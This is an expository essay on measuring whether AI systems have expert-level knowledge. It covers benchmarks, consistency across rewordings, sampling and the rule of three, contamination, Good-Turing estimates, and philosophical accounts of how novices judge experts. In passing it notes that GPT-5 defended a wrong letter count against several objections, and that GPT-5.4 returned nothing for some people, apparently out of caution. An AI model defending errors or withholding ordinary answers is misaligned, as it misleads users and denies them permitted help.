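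A factor also describes a group of systems and need not fit every member. If one developer removed virology from a model's training text as a safety measure, that model could be weak in virology even though its biology scores would lead people to expect competence. Factor analysis could help testers notice this weakness, but only after they had tested virology and found a score much lower than the model's other scores would predict.

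### One agent across 24 domains

A real system's profile can be hard to interpret even when every field has a score. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 research agents, systems that search for material and write a long report on request. The benchmark has 144 requests in 24 domains, from health and politics to fashion and travel. Each request has a hidden checklist of about 300 items derived from links between Wikipedia articles. A language model judges which items the report covers.

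Huang and colleagues calculate two scores from the checklist. Depth measures how far a report follows chains of connected facts. Breadth measures how fully it covers the main directions within its topic, a narrower sense of the word than how many fields a system knows. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a report can't get a high score by doing well on only one.

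Claude Opus 5 came first with average coverage of 57%, ranging from 45% on industrial topics to 68% on software development. The checklist records omissions, so these figures do not mean that much of what it wrote was wrong. The agents saw only the request, and a specialist who had to guess 300 hidden items would also miss many.

Relative to the other agents, Opus did at least as well on industrial topics, its worst domain, as on software development, its best. Fifteen of the 16 agents had their lowest score on industrial topics, and the average for all agents was 29% there and 54% on software development. Opus was 14 points above the average on software and 17 points above it on industrial topics, so its lower score there may not mean that it knows much less about industry than about software.

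The industrial requests may have been harder. Each domain covers only two Wikipedia topics, with three requests each, so one awkward topic can lower the whole domain's score. Opus came first in every domain except literature, where OpenAI's o3 Deep Research beat it by 53% to 50%. With only six requests, that difference could easily be chance.

A system may score low in a field because it knows little about the subject or because the questions are hard, and its score profile alone does not show which. Comparing its scores with those of specialists who answer the same questions with the same access to search would help.

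### Following one subject down

A model can do well on a broad exam with only introductory knowledge of each subject. A good oral examiner detects this by asking about whatever a student has just said. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) automates that method. It might first ask a model what causes influenza and, if the model correctly mentions influenza viruses, then ask which mutations make them resistant to the drug oseltamivir. Before each question, it looks up a fact to check the answer against.

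The questions become more specialised at each level. Levels 1 to 3 cover common knowledge, levels 4 to 6 textbook knowledge and levels 7 to 9 professional knowledge, and later levels draw on research papers. A wrong answer ends a line of questioning. By default, the program still asks 30 questions at every level, dividing them among the remaining lines, so that results at deeper levels don't depend on a single lucky answer. It stops when too few lines are left.

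Sheppert tested five models in medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. The average depth at which their answers held up ranged from 3.45 to 7.55 levels, depending on the model and the subject. No model led in all four subjects, so a single ranking from a broad exam would have misled someone choosing a model for at least one of them.

Five models and four subjects are too few to establish how often this happens in general, and with 30 questions per level, some changes in order may be chance. The models also got different questions. A model that mentions an obscure detail tends to get a harder question than one that sticks to basics, which could penalise the more knowledgeable model. If the program finds no fact to check an answer against, it counts the line as failed even if the model knows the subject well. Sheppert also warns that the results depend on which model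 marks the answers, and recommends using them only for comparison.

To find out whether a model's knowledge gets thinner with depth, testers should check whether its accuracy falls from one level of specialisation to the next. An early mistake in a single line of follow-up questions is not enough evidence, because a model can make one even if its accuracy is the same at every level. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly at every level would give an average of four correct answers before its first mistake. With an accuracy of 88%, the average would be about seven.

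### Right once and right every time

Any score for a field or level also depends on how often testers ask each question, because a model may answer differently when they repeat or reword it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms for consistency from human testing. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated sittings of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of it.

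*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, combines both ideas using easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote its 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related ones and put them repeatedly to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

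Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best and was right every time on 92.4% of the families. When a model needed to be right only once, the top twelve all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The difference between the two scores is much larger for weaker models. Among twelve representative models that Kelly and colleagues compare, the least consistent was right every time on only 18.6% of the families, although all twelve were right at least once on 98.5% or more.

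A small error rate lowers a model's score much more when the model must get several answers in a row right. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 92% of the time, and 16 in a row about 72% of the time. The drop from nearly 100% to 92.4% could therefore come from rare, scattered mistakes, even if the model isn't weak on particular kinds of question.

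The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. This is a less strict version of the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results have limited bearing on written questions about law or history. But they do show that a system able to answer specialists' questions can still be unreliable on simple ones.

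Rewording a question can change whether a model answers correctly more often than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared more than twenty models on several wordings of the same questions. In one experiment, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Independent judges had confirmed that the wordings meant the same thing.

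Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility, *A*, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. If someone tries *k* wordings at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*, and the chance that all succeed is *A*^*k*. Averaging each probability over all the questions gives two scores for the model, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

The contrast between even and patchy systems also applies to different wordings of a question. Suppose one model answers every question correctly in 80% of its wordings, while another answers 80% of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. Both average 80%. If each question is tested in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model is right at least once on nearly 100% of the questions but right every time on only 33%. The second scores 80% on both measures.

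Faghih and colleagues used two measures, one requiring every answer to a question to be right and the other requiring only one right answer. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the better model depended on the measure in 53% of cases. Some trade-off is almost unavoidable when the averages are equal, because with two wordings the two measures always add up to twice the average, so a model that gains on one must lose on the other. The size of the differences is more informative. In 11 of the 118 pairs, each model led by more than 2 points on one of the measures. The largest reversal was between two small versions of Meta's Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. One led by 10.0 points when every answer had to be right, and the other led by 9.3 points when one right answer was enough.

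On MMLU, the typical model answered 37% of the questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. Part of that figure probably comes from guessing among the four options, so one correct answer in five wordings is hardly evidence of knowledge. Counting every question a model has answered correctly at least once can therefore overstate how much of a field it covers, especially on multiple-choice tests.

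The best starting point for testing the expert claim is the average score over single answers to many natural wordings, since most users ask once and in their own words. Requiring a correct answer every time is reasonable for some uses, such as checking drug doses, but specialists should then face the same requirement. Specialists' 65% on GPQA comes from single attempts, and people can also change their answers when a question is reworded. Comparing that 65% with how often a model is right five times out of five would hold the model to a stricter standard than the specialists faced.

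## From a sample of questions to any question

Every score comes from a limited set of questions, but the claim also covers questions that nobody has put to the system yet. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview a thousand people to learn how millions will vote. They can solve it, within a margin of error, because they know which group they are studying and can choose people from it at random. People who test AI systems can seldom specify the full set of questions the claim covers or choose from it at random.

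### What 300 perfect answers establish

A system that gets 300 out of 300 questions right could still have an error rate above zero. If it were wrong on average once in 200 questions, it would still get all 300 right about 22% of the time. It makes more sense to use the result to estimate how high the error rate could be before a perfect score became implausible.

If the system errs on a share *p* of all questions and testers draw *n* of them independently at random, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, a result is implausible when its chance is below 5%, so the highest plausible error rate is the solution of

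(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system answers 300 questions without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With no errors, the upper limit would be about 10% after 30 questions and 0.12% after 2,500, the number of questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

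A service that handled ten million questions a day with an error rate of 1% would give 100,000 wrong answers daily. To bring the limit down to one error in a million, testers would have to check three million answers and find no errors. No number of correct answers would bring it down to zero, so a test can never prove that a system correctly answers every question in an unlimited range, although a single wrong answer disproves it. Testers can prove such a claim only for a finite list, such as the capitals of the world's countries, by asking every question on it.

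The rule also fails if the questions are not drawn at random. Lample and Charton tested their integration program only on formulas whose integrals can be written with standard functions. Testing it on a million more of these formulas would not have revealed that it was bound to fail on all the others.

Similar questions cause a milder version of this problem. If 300 questions come in 30 groups of ten, and a system that gets one question in a group right gets them all right, testers have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%.

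A company can also invalidate the calculation by choosing which result to publish. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model, each of which is wrong 1% of the time. The chance that at least one version answers all 300 questions correctly is about 63%, and the company can publish only that result.

### Which questions the test stands for

Testers who want to draw questions at random must first decide what to draw them from. They could use the questions that users ask, the questions that experts consider important, or everything that could be asked. A system's score is its average accuracy across kinds of question, weighted by how common each kind is in the chosen source, so the choice of source can affect the score more than the choice of system. The figures in this table are invented.

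| Kind of question | System's accuracy | Share of users' questions | Share of experts' questions | Share if every subject counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| Specialist | 70% | 9% | 60% | 9% |
| Obscure | 25% | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| Overall score | | 92% | 66% | 30% |

All three scores are correct, and they describe the same system. A company that runs a public chatbot would reasonably care about the 92%. A hospital might prefer a fourth set of weights, based on the harm a wrong answer could do, since a question about a rare drug interaction may matter more than a thousand questions about opening hours.

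The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a test that used the first kind of population. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers took questions such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" from what audiences had typed into search engines, and did not consider difficulty when choosing them. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45%. Sourcing issues, such as citing an article that did not support the claim, were the most common. Significant sourcing issues appeared in 31% of answers, and significant accuracy issues in 20%.

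ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default at the time, and the journalists considered 78% of its answers either completely accurate or wrong only in minor ways. A few months earlier, GPT-4o had scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. The assistant could search the web in the journalists' test, and the exam kept only questions that strong models had failed. Each figure describes GPT-4o's performance on one population of questions, not its accuracy in general.

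Results also varied widely across the 30 questions. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An examiner who had used only the six questions with the fewest issues would have reported an average of about 15%, compared with 44% for the six with the most.

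The study collected many answers, but the number of questions matters more for conclusions about news questions in general. Even if every assistant had answered all 30 perfectly, the error rate on other news questions could still have been about 10%, by the rule of three. The questions were also not chosen at random. The organisers started from the most popular searches and kept those on which most of the broadcasters had published something, so the test left out obscure questions for which an assistant would find few sources.

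The choice of questions may also explain part of an apparent improvement. The BBC found significant issues in 51% of answers in an earlier round and in 37% in its part of the new study. But the new study, which was larger, had to settle its questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about developing stories, which are known to be difficult for assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026. That figure is a poor guide to current assistants, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the free version of ChatGPT by October 2025.

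It is impossible to draw at random from all possible questions with each equally likely, because there are infinitely many. If each question's chance were zero, the chances would add up to zero, and if it were above zero, they would add up to more than 100%. Some questions must therefore be likelier than others, and the score depends on how the examiner sets those likelihoods. There are endless sums such as "What is 7 plus 12,408?", which any calculator gets right, and endless questions about chessboards with several white kings, which have no answer. An examiner could fill a test of any length with either kind.

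### The questions nobody thought to ask

In practice, most tests contain what their writers happened to think of. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Researchers call the resulting error availability bias. An examiner writing questions about Martin Luther King will probably ask for his date of birth, and is much less likely to ask for the subject of his doctoral thesis. A model could therefore know a great deal that the tests never cover, or have gaps that they don't detect.

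Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, try to avoid this bias by not asking specific questions at all. Their benchmark, BeQu, consists of 10,000 subjects drawn at random from the titles of Wikipedia articles, after filters that remove very short articles and ambiguous names. The researchers ask a model to list every fact it knows about a subject as short three-part statements, such as "Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw". They compare the list with statements taken from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, and calculate two scores:

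- *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference statements that the model's list covers.

Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects. No model had a recall above 35%. GPT-5.4 had the best balance of the two scores, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 26%. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, reached the highest precision, 83%, by writing very little, and its recall was 9%. Most models made few statements that the reference texts contradicted. For GPT-5.4, the texts contradicted about 5% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted 28%. In an early trial, however, GPT-5.4 said that the architect Bruce Goff designed the Donald L. Conner House and that it was in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference texts contradicted both statements.

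The low recall is not strong evidence of ignorance, because it depends heavily on how much a model tends to write. When Giordano and Razniewski had Claude Opus 4.6 reason briefly, it covered 17% of the reference statements. When they let it reason at length, it covered 31%, although its stored knowledge was the same. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects on the low reasoning setting and for 15 on the high one. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect was deliberate caution about individuals. A human expert would also score badly, since a historian asked to say everything she knows about Aquinas would stop long before she had covered it all.

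The reference texts are also incomplete. For a sample of subjects, 20 web pages contained only about 41% of the information in 200 pages. A true statement found only on the other 180 pages would count against a model's precision but would not affect its recall.

BeQu has a large advantage over an exam written by experts because its subjects are close to a random sample of those with Wikipedia articles. Its margins of error therefore have a clear meaning, as long as readers remember what was sampled. Wikipedia's editors decided which subjects have articles, and random sampling gives a little-known footballer the same weight as Napoleon. Giordano and Razniewski classed 62% of the subjects as the least popular kind, with few entries in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The scores are therefore more like those in the last column of the invented table than those in the column for users'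 questions.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) let the model choose the subjects as well. GPT-5-mini wrote an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked the terms that deserved their own articles. It then wrote those articles and repeated the process until there were about a million. The researchers drew 1,000 articles at random, and Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567. For these, another model picked out up to ten claims per article and compared them with the Wikipedia text. It found that 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were false and 30.5% could not be settled.

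Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with the scores above 90% that leading models get on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Based on this gap of more than 21 points, they argue that such tests overstate how reliable models are when they write at length. But the comparison counts every unsettled claim as a failure, and MMLU has no unsettled category because every question has an answer in the key.

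The share of claims that are true is between 68.4%, if every unsettled claim is false, and about 99%, if every one is true. It reaches 90% if 71% of the unsettled claims are true. Among the claims that Wikipedia did settle, about 97% were right, well above 71%. The unsettled claims are probably less accurate, because models do worst on facts that few texts mention, and Wikipedia is also less likely to cover those facts. The true share could therefore be above or below 90%.

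*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the website where readers can browse the articles, gives an example of how much an article's score can depend on the reference used to check it. GPT-5-mini wrote an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of its ten claims and contradicted none. A selection of other reliable websites supported five of the remaining six, so the score could have risen from 40% to 90% with no change to the text. Other websites helped less with subjects that Wikipedia lacks. Saeed and Razniewski found usable pages in 311 of 433 such cases, and those pages supported 57.6% of the claims.

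Two other differences make the comparison with MMLU hard to interpret. Guessing among the options raises a model's score on MMLU. In the encyclopedia, GPT-5-mini chose what to write about and could leave out anything it was unsure of, which makes it look more accurate there.

Saeed and Razniewski's own figures are better evidence that the choice of subjects matters. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims in articles one link away from Vannevar Bush, but only 56% in articles six links away. The share of false claims never rose above 2%, while the share that could not be settled grew from 4% to 43%. The researchers conclude that the model "is not asserting more falsehoods at depth". That conclusion is too strong, because a claim that nobody could check may still be false. The companion paper acknowledges that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

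A model that chooses its own subjects is also hard to compare with other models. Saeed and Razniewski started GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and Llama from the same article on Bush and compared the first 120,000 subjects each produced. Only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections. Wikipedia supported 89% of GPT-5-mini's claims about the shared subjects, but 79% of its claims about a sample of the others. A model that reached obscure subjects sooner would therefore have scored lower.

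### Estimating what has not come up yet

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Good published in 1953. It doesn't require a list of everything that exists, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to name a composer. It names 40 different composers, and 12 of them come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be a new composer is

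*n*₁/*n* = 12/100 = 12%

where *n*₁ is the number of items that appeared once and *n* is the number of answers. To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 100 answers and checking whether it appears among the other 99. If it is one of the 12 composers named once, it does not, so it would have been new. If it is anyone else, it would not have been new. Twelve of the 100 answers would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, which makes 12% a sensible estimate for the next one.

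The same calculation works for users' questions. If a company sorts 10,000 questions into kinds and finds 500 kinds with only one question, the chance that the next question is of an unfamiliar kind is about 5%. Even a perfect record on the familiar kinds would not show how the system handles that 5%. The estimate also shows why Gorgias's boast that nobody had asked him anything new for years was partly reasonable. If none of the recent questions was the first of its kind, the next one probably won't be either, provided it comes from the same sort of audience. Gorgias's next questioners, Chaerephon and Socrates, were a different sort of audience.

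It is harder to estimate how many new items a much larger sample would reveal. Suppose that an item turns up λ times on average in a sample of the present size, at random and independently of the other items. The chance that the sample misses it is e^(−λ), and the chance that a further sample, *t* times as large, includes it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two, adding up over all items and expanding the result as a series gives an estimate of the number of new items:

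*t* × *n*₁ − *t*² × *n*₂ + *t*³ × *n*₃ − …

Here *n*₂ is the number of items seen exactly twice, *n*₃ the number seen three times, and so on. For a second sample of the same size, *t* is 1 and the formula works well. For a sample 100 times as large, each item seen twice subtracts 10,000 and each item seen three times adds a million, so the result is useless.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, therefore used a smoothed version to answer the question in their subtitle, "How Many Theorems Do LLMs Know?" It multiplies each term by the chance of getting at least *s* successes in *k* tries, when each try succeeds with probability 1/(*t* + 1):

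new items ≈ the sum, for *s* from 1 to *k*, of −(−*t*)^*s* × P(at least *s* successes) × *n*ₛ

The factor shrinks quickly as *s* grows, which keeps the powers of *t* under control. The researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems. They looked up the names in Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, discarded those they could not find, and merged different names for the same theorem. Then they estimated how many theorems would turn up in a sample 100 times as large. These are some of the results for names that include the word "theorem":

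| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but the estimate puts ChatGPT-4o ahead. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because the newer model learned from more text. If so, merely counting the names would have ranked the two models wrongly.

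The bottom row suggests that the totals don't measure knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading model in early 2025, and it is unlikely to have known less than a sixth as many theorems as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It more likely kept giving the same famous examples. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in reply to one prompt. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised the totals, which supports this explanation. They also point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

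The calculation depends on two further assumptions. One is that theorems appear independently of each other, which cannot be quite right when the model writes 20 at a time and tries not to repeat itself. The other is that the pattern continues far beyond the data. The researchers tested their method by hiding part of the sample, and they accurately predicted what was in it. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, and the published totals are for a sample 100 times as large.

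At that distance, small changes in the counts have large effects on the estimate. With *k* = 6, one of the settings the researchers tried, each theorem seen twice lowers the estimate by about 14 and each theorem seen three times raises it by about 19. If ten of the theorems seen twice had appeared a third time, the estimate would rise by more than 300, which is over twice ChatGPT-4o's lead of 125 over ChatGPT-3.5.

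### Questions the model has already seen

Researchers often publish their test questions so that others can repeat the test, and developers collect training text from the web. A model may therefore have seen the questions, and even the answers, before the test. This is called contamination. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in a field and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test questions. It will get all of those right and 80% of the others, for a score of 86%. On a test with new questions, it would score about 80%.

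Contamination undermines the rule of three even when testers draw their questions at random. A random draw makes the questions typical of the population, but they are no longer typical for a model that has trained on them. The model could get 300 out of 300 right and still fail often on questions it hasn't seen.

One remedy is to use questions written after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, for instance, keeps collecting new problems from programming competitions, according to Artificial Analysis. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, though, so a change in the score could come from the model or the questions. Open prompts such as BeQu's are harder to prepare for, because there is no short answer to memorise. But Giordano and Razniewski have published their subjects and reference texts, so a developer could train a model on them.

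Another remedy is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. If a model has memorised the public ones, it should do better on them than on the private ones. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of specialist facts, has both kinds. Its main score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives none for questions the model declines. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the public and private scores of 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

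This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions. It also means that a model's score on the public questions predicts its score on the private ones quite precisely. Testers have confirmed here, as they rarely do, that a result on one sample carries over to questions outside it.

The average difference is more informative than the correlation, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If every model had gained exactly 10 points on the public questions by memorising answers, the correlation would be just as high, but the average difference would have shown the gain. If only one of the 86 models had gained 17 points, however, the average would have changed by just 0.2, so a buyer who suspects a particular model would learn more from that model's own pair of scores.

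The private questions may also not stay private, because testers have to send them to the developer's computers if the model runs only there. If the developer stored the questions and trained on them, the model's scores would rise on both sets, so comparing the scores would not reveal the training. Training on many other questions of the same style would have the same effect without anyone seeing the private set, though the model may then really have learned something.

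A more basic limit is that the public and private sets have the same origin. Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to generate the benchmark's original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, with instructions that favoured precise, unambiguous questions. They also filtered the questions to keep the test hard for leading models. Agreement between scores on the two sets supports conclusions about other questions that this process would produce. The process would rarely produce an ambiguous question like the nurse's about the maximum dose of "MS". A model that always guessed which drug a nurse meant instead of asking could still have identical public and private scores.

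## Who can judge the answers

An examiner who knows no anatomy can mark an answer about a hummingbird's tail only by relying on an answer key, a specialist or another machine, and then has to judge whether to trust that source. If the AI system is more accurate than the examiner on a subject, the examiner may mark a correct answer wrong.

### The doctor and the pretender

In Plato's *Charmides* (Lamb's 1927 translation), Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", which lets people know what they know and what they don't. Socrates says such a science would be a great benefit if it worked, because people could leave each task to those who understood it. But he doubts that anyone could use it to tell a real doctor from a pretender.

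1. What makes a branch of knowledge the one it is, and not another, is its subject. The subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one must therefore examine him on health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
3. Nobody can judge either of these without knowing medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and in general a craftsman can recognise only a "fellow-artist".

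Somebody with Critias's general science could tell at most that the man knew something, but not that it was medicine. Similarly, a modern testing expert who understands statistics but no medicine can find out whether a system gives the same diagnosis every time, but not whether the diagnosis is correct.

If the argument is sound, no one person could judge a system that is supposed to know every subject unless they knew every subject too. A panel with a specialist from each field avoids this problem, and Humanity's Last Exam took roughly that approach. But someone has to choose the panel, which raises the same question of who can judge its members. A panel also helps little with answers that go beyond what any specialist knows.

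Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis may well notice that the fever has gone. Since Plato's test covers what the doctor does as well as what he says, a layperson can judge some of it by the results.

### What a novice can go by

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) takes up a modern form of Plato's problem, in which a novice who can't judge the subject hears two apparent experts contradict each other. He lists five sources of evidence the novice could use to choose between them: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

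Another philosopher, Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these sources but argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack. He thinks these sources mostly extend trust from people a novice already trusts to others. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will check credentials as carefully as everyone else but will accept those issued by the wrong institutions.

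Both writers have human experts in mind. Some of their five sources work much less well for a language model.

When two experts argue, a novice usually can't tell whether their premises are true, but may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts who lack that practice. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, and GPT-5 defended its wrong count of the letter b in "blueberry" against several objections. So a model's ability to answer every objection is very weak evidence that it is right. Users can still check some parts of an argument without special training, such as whether a cited court case exists.

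Agreement seems more promising, since one can easily ask five models instead of one. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Let *H* be a claim, and suppose that expert X believes it. The weight of this evidence is the ratio

P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)

If expert Y believes *H* too, the novice should multiply the ratio by

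P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y's agreement also adds no evidence if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that figure doesn't depend on whether *H* is true. Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake.

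Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user starts with no idea which answer is right. If one model says "yes", the odds that "yes" is correct are 4 to 1 (0.8/0.2), or 80%. If the second model agrees and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second model repeats the first one's right answers 95% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.8), and the probability rises to 83%. Leading models learn from much of the same text, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. Levy adds that outsiders can seldom judge how independent experts are of one another, because scientists have good reasons to rely on each other's work and the right amount of reliance differs from field to field.

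Credentials are also a form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered what the field considers basic. A machine can pass the same examination, but its pass is weaker evidence than a person's of skills the examination didn't test. Appraisal by specialists is better evidence if they have questioned the system about their own field. But the novice then has to know which specialists to believe, and Levy objects that this is the original problem again.

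Evidence of bias is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies also publish test results for their own products, which is a reason to look for an independent test but doesn't show whether any particular answer is right.

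### Track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and obvious at another. Today it takes astronomy to know whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If somebody keeps being right about such things in advance, they must have some method that others lack.

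In the same way, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it runs after a repair. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers. One recovery could still be a coincidence, so the novice should look for repeated recoveries and compare them with what happens to untreated patients.

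Levy replies that when new brake pads work well, the owner learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, the owner would need something like a trial that assigned drivers to mechanics at random. Levy also thinks that track records seldom settle the disputes in which people most need help, because where the record is clear, people have usually consulted it already and stopped arguing.

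A machine's track record is much easier to compile than a doctor's, because testers can put thousands of questions to the machine in a day and keep every answer. But developers replace their models every few months, so much of the record comes from earlier models. Goldman allows novices to extend some trust from proven experts to people those experts have trained. A new model from the same developer may deserve some trust for a similar reason, but testing the new model takes little effort and is much more reliable.

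Levy mentions ChatGPT as a case where success is easy to see. He has little hope of understanding how it works, but he can tell when it breaks down because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. A wrong drug dose in a well-written paragraph, however, looks just like a right one, and this is the kind of error that matters for the claim that an AI has expert-level knowledge.

Even accurate records of past predictions can mislead a group whose members use them to decide whom to copy. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, updated their opinion with some random error, and could see how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. In one version, the scientists judged each other's reliability but formed their opinions alone. In the other, they mixed their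 own results with the average opinion of those with the best records. The second group ended up less accurate, and prestige within it was a worse guide to who was right, because its members settled too early on the opinions of a few.

This doesn't count against a user who only compares the records of several models. It would be more relevant if developers trained new models on the answers of whichever model ranked highest.

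Track records are the most useful of Goldman's five sources for judging a machine, but only on questions whose answers laypeople can eventually see for themselves. Specialists can appraise answers within their own fields, if somebody can identify the specialists. Bias is a reason for caution. Fluent argument from a model and agreement among similar models are much weaker evidence than they would be from people.

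### Passing for a physicist

If only craftsmen can recognise a fellow craftsman, they could act as the judges. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have tried this with an adapted version of Turing's imitation game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original game, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be a woman, and has to decide which is which. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine. In Collins and Evans's version, the judges belong to a group, such as physicists in one specialty, and try to tell a real member from someone who only talks like one.

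Collins had spent nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, without becoming a physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call what he acquired "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to carry it out. They recount part of a 2000 argument between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether its planned detectors would work. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already got its noise down to the necessary level, and that the extra length of the real detectors, which would be 4 kilometres long, would supply the remaining sensitivity.

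Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique that the large detectors would need, and learned that it had not. He also asked whether some noise could depend on how the machine was set up. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought that kind of noise could be dealt with through hard work and was not a fundamental obstacle. Collins had based his side of the argument on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, so the exchange is only partly evidence of his own insight. But he had to understand those views well enough to see where they applied.

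Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, but the conditions helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions, the judges did not ask personal ones (such as who had supervised his doctorate), and somebody edited the dialogues to remove obvious stylistic clues. Collins and Evans list these restrictions themselves and say that a person can have interactional expertise without being able to pass such a game.

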